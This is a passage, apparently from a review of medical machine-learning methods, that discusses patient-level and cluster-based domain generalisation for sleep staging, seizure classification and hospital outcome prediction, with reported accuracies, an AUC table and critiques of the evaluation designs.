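Their network learns from pairs of segments from the same person. It estimates a vector meant to describe the person from one segment, then reconstructs the other segment's features from this vector and that other segment's label. Training it this way means the vector tends to capture what the two segments share apart from the label. The network then removes the part of each segment's features that points in the same direction as the vector, and predicts the sleep stage from what remains.

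On the home recordings from the sleep data, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.6%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.5 points over five random splits. A rival method scored 90.2% and had a slightly higher average F-score. Always answering "awake" would score 69% on this version of the data, so these figures are not comparable with those for the age bands. Accuracy rose more, from 64.5% to 67.5%, for classifying seizure patterns in a dataset with 2,702 patients. Training took about 7% longer per pass through the sleep data.

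Yang and colleagues divided the patients at random, so they tested the method on new people from the same mix of ages. A team could combine the method with an age split by treating each of the 84 people under 80 as a domain and testing on the over-80s. The method would then learn from 84 domains instead of three, but the researchers would still have only one held-out group to draw conclusions from.

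The method also assumes that the features identifying a patient are mostly irrelevant to the outcome. This is plausible for sleep stages, which change through the night, but not strictly true, since people over 80 spend long hours awake. The assumption is riskier for a diagnosis. Every segment from a person with Parkinson's disease has the same label, so a network that removes what a person's segments have in common could remove signs of the disease.

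### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, object that a separate domain for each patient is unnecessary, because similar patients can share one. Their method, SLDG, finds the groups from patient records. It represents each patient separately for each type of record, such as diagnoses, treatments and medication, then clusters the patients within each type. Five types with ten clusters each give 50 groups to handle, instead of 100,000 possible combinations. Each cluster has its own classifier, and the prediction for a new patient is an average of the classifiers' predictions, with more weight on the nearest clusters.

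They tested it on a held-out region of eICU and on later years in MIMIC-IV:

| Task | Ordinary training (AUC) | ManyDG | SLDG | Trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, new region | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.677 |
| Death, new region | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| Readmission, later years | 0.665 | 0.676 | 0.690 | 0.693 |
| Death, later years | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.898 |

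SLDG did best among the methods that had not seen the target data, and training took only 18–20% longer. But its largest gain was over a baseline close to chance. Wu and colleagues chose to hold out the Midwest because it had the largest gap in a pilot study, so the benefits would probably be smaller in other regions. Their standard deviations, mostly 0.01, come from resampling the test data 1,000 times, so they reflect uncertainty about patients in one region and one later period. The study therefore has two held-out groups, however many clusters the algorithm finds.

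Clustering also needs a lot of data. SLDG keeps a subcluster only if it contains at least 500 patients, five times as many people as the whole sleep dataset. On the eICU readmission task, performance first rose with the number of clusters, then fell as the model began to overfit.
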